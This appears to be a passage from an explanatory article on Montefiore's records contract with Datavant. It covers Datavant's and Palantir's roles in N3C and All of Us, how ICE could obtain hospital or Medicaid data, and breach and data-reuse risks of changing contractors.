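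The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) is a research database of hospital records. Datavant's 2022 award announcement, *The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, says that the database runs on Palantir's Foundry software and that Datavant's technology links its records with other data. By December 2025 the database held records of more than 19.8 million patients from over 80 institutions, according to *More common than we thought*, a study that used it.

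Datavant's and Palantir's software do different jobs there. According to the Regenstrief Institute's instructions for hospitals (2022), the hospital submits files of tokens, the codes that stand in for patients' identities. Regenstrief, a research organization in Indiana, uses Datavant's tools to work out which tokens belong to the same person. The clinical data is stored separately, in the database that runs on Palantir's software. Regenstrief tells hospitals that the token files are not intended for that database.

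Patients could still reasonably object to N3C, because most were never asked for consent. An NIH ethics board waived that requirement, according to *Insights from an N3C RECOVER EHR-based cohort study characterizing SARS-CoV-2 reinfections*. The waiver covered a limited data set, which under HIPAA leaves out names and street addresses but can include dates and ZIP codes.

The other project is All of Us, which aims to enroll more than a million volunteers. Datavant (2023) announced that it had joined a center that would link volunteers' data to insurance claims, death records and environmental data. Datavant lists 12 subcontractors, including Palantir, and NIH's list of awards also includes both companies. Palantir's announcement calls its software the center's "digital backbone" and does not mention Datavant. Palantir also says the center will explore linking electronic health records, but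 only for volunteers who have agreed to share them.

There may be another overlap at OneMedNet, a data company whose platform runs on Palantir's software and includes about 47 million patients with Datavant tokens, according to BriefGlance's *OneMedNet Integrates Palantir Foundry, Bolsters Real-World Data Network*.

The term "Palantir-connected" is therefore defensible, but it could easily mislead patients. Datavant and Palantir can work on the same government projects without buying anything from each other, and neither project involves sending charts to insurers. For Montefiore's records to reach Palantir through those projects, Datavant would have to take them from its paperwork service and use them for something else. HIPAA forbids that unless the hospital's agreement or another law allows it. The hospital's denial covers only the program it bought, so it can be true even though the two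 companies work together elsewhere.

Montefiore might also contribute records to N3C, as many academic hospitals do. If so, some of its patients' data is already on Palantir's software, and canceling the Datavant contract would not remove it.

A hospital can also work much more directly with Palantir. Tampa General Hospital (2024) announced that it had chosen Palantir's AI software as its main platform for coordinating care, including assigning beds and staff. There is no sign that Montefiore has done anything similar.

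### Immigration status in the chart

The union's claim that the records "could include immigration status" is fair. New York doesn't require hospitals to ask patients about their immigration status, and a chart usually has no field for it, but the chart can still contain information about it. A social worker may write that a patient is afraid of deportation, or a clerk may scan a foreign passport as identification. The type of insurance can also reveal it. New York's emergency Medicaid pays for emergency care for people whose immigration status excludes them from most regular Medicaid, and anyone who deals with a patient's insurer will see that coverage.

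Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could try to get records from a hospital in several ways:

| What ICE presents | What the hospital has to do |
| --- | --- |
| A judge's order or search warrant for the records | Comply, unless a court blocks or narrows it |
| An administrative subpoena, which ICE issues itself | HIPAA may permit it to comply, but if it refuses, ICE has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena |
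| An administrative arrest warrant, which an immigration officer signs | Nothing, because the warrant gives no right to search records |

ICE could serve the same papers on a contractor that holds copies of the records. The hospital's lawyers might challenge a subpoena that a contractor would obey, since the contractor has less to lose if patients stop trusting it. A hospital can reduce this risk by requiring the contractor to forward any such demand before answering it, but it's unclear whether Montefiore did. The nurses' contract has guidelines on immigration agents, but they would probably be little help if ICE sent a subpoena to Datavant's office in Arizona.

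ICE has already obtained health data without going to a hospital or a contractor. States report data on their Medicaid patients to a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). In January 2026, CMS gave ICE data on millions of people, including some in the country legally, and ICE shared it with Palantir, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir runs an app called ELITE that shows ICE agents the addresses of noncitizens who may be subject to deportation.

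A federal judge had ruled in December 2025 that CMS could share only certain details, such as addresses and immigration status, about people without lawful status in the states that had sued. The January data went well beyond that, and in late May the judge temporarily stopped the sharing. In July the government admitted that CMS had sent ICE the same data again by mistake. ICE then found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January file. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data on the government's instructions.

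Nurses therefore had good reason to be alarmed about Palantir. On 27 August, National Nurses United, the national union NYSNA is affiliated with, demonstrated to demand that hospitals cut ties with the company. WAMU's *D.C. area nurses join nationwide protests over sharing of health data* (2026) reports that nurses in Washington and other cities took part.

But nothing in NPR's account involves Datavant. A Bronx patient on Medicaid would have faced the same risk even if Montefiore had kept the 12 nurses and never hired the company.

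### Would another contractor be safer?

Changing contractors would do little to prevent the theft of patients' records. NYC Health + Hospitals' *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) reports that an intruder had access to the city's public hospital system from about 25 November 2025 to 11 February 2026 and copied files, apparently after a security breach at a vendor. In a separate notice, NYC Health + Hospitals (2026) told patients about a breach at another contractor, Solventum, after which the attacker posted patients' information on the dark web.

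Keeping the work in the hospital also carries risks. In 2013 a Montefiore employee stole 12,517 patients' data and sold it to identity thieves. In 2024 Montefiore agreed to pay the federal health department $4.75 million in a case that began with the theft.

| Objection | Would a different contractor solve it? |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders can open patients' charts | No, if they still choose the pages |
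| Criminals could steal the records | No, though its security might be better |
| ICE could subpoena the contractor | No |
| The contractor works on projects with Palantir | Yes, if it has no such projects |
| The contractor could reuse the data without names | Perhaps, depending on its business and the agreement |

The last objection in the table is probably the strongest one against Datavant in particular, though it doesn't appear in the nurses' published complaints. HIPAA does not protect records once a company has properly removed identifying information, so the company can share or sell them without the patient's consent. A contractor may do this with a hospital's records only if its business associate agreement allows it. Datavant would have more use for that permission than a firm that only copies records, because it also runs a network that links health data from more than 350 companies.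 The credit bureau TransUnion uses its partnership with Datavant to help health care and drug companies measure how well their outreach to patients works.

There is no evidence that Datavant adds records from its paperwork service to this network. Datavant calls the medical records it obtains from hospitals and doctors for drug companies' research "patient-consented". Montefiore could settle the matter by publishing the part of its agreement that covers data without names.

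Montefiore already allows commercial use of patients' data under another deal. In October 2025, it announced that it had joined a consortium run by Dandelion Health, a private company (Montefiore Einstein, 2025). The consortium gives drug companies and AI developers what Montefiore calls "secure and ethical access" to patients' scans, clinical notes and other records.
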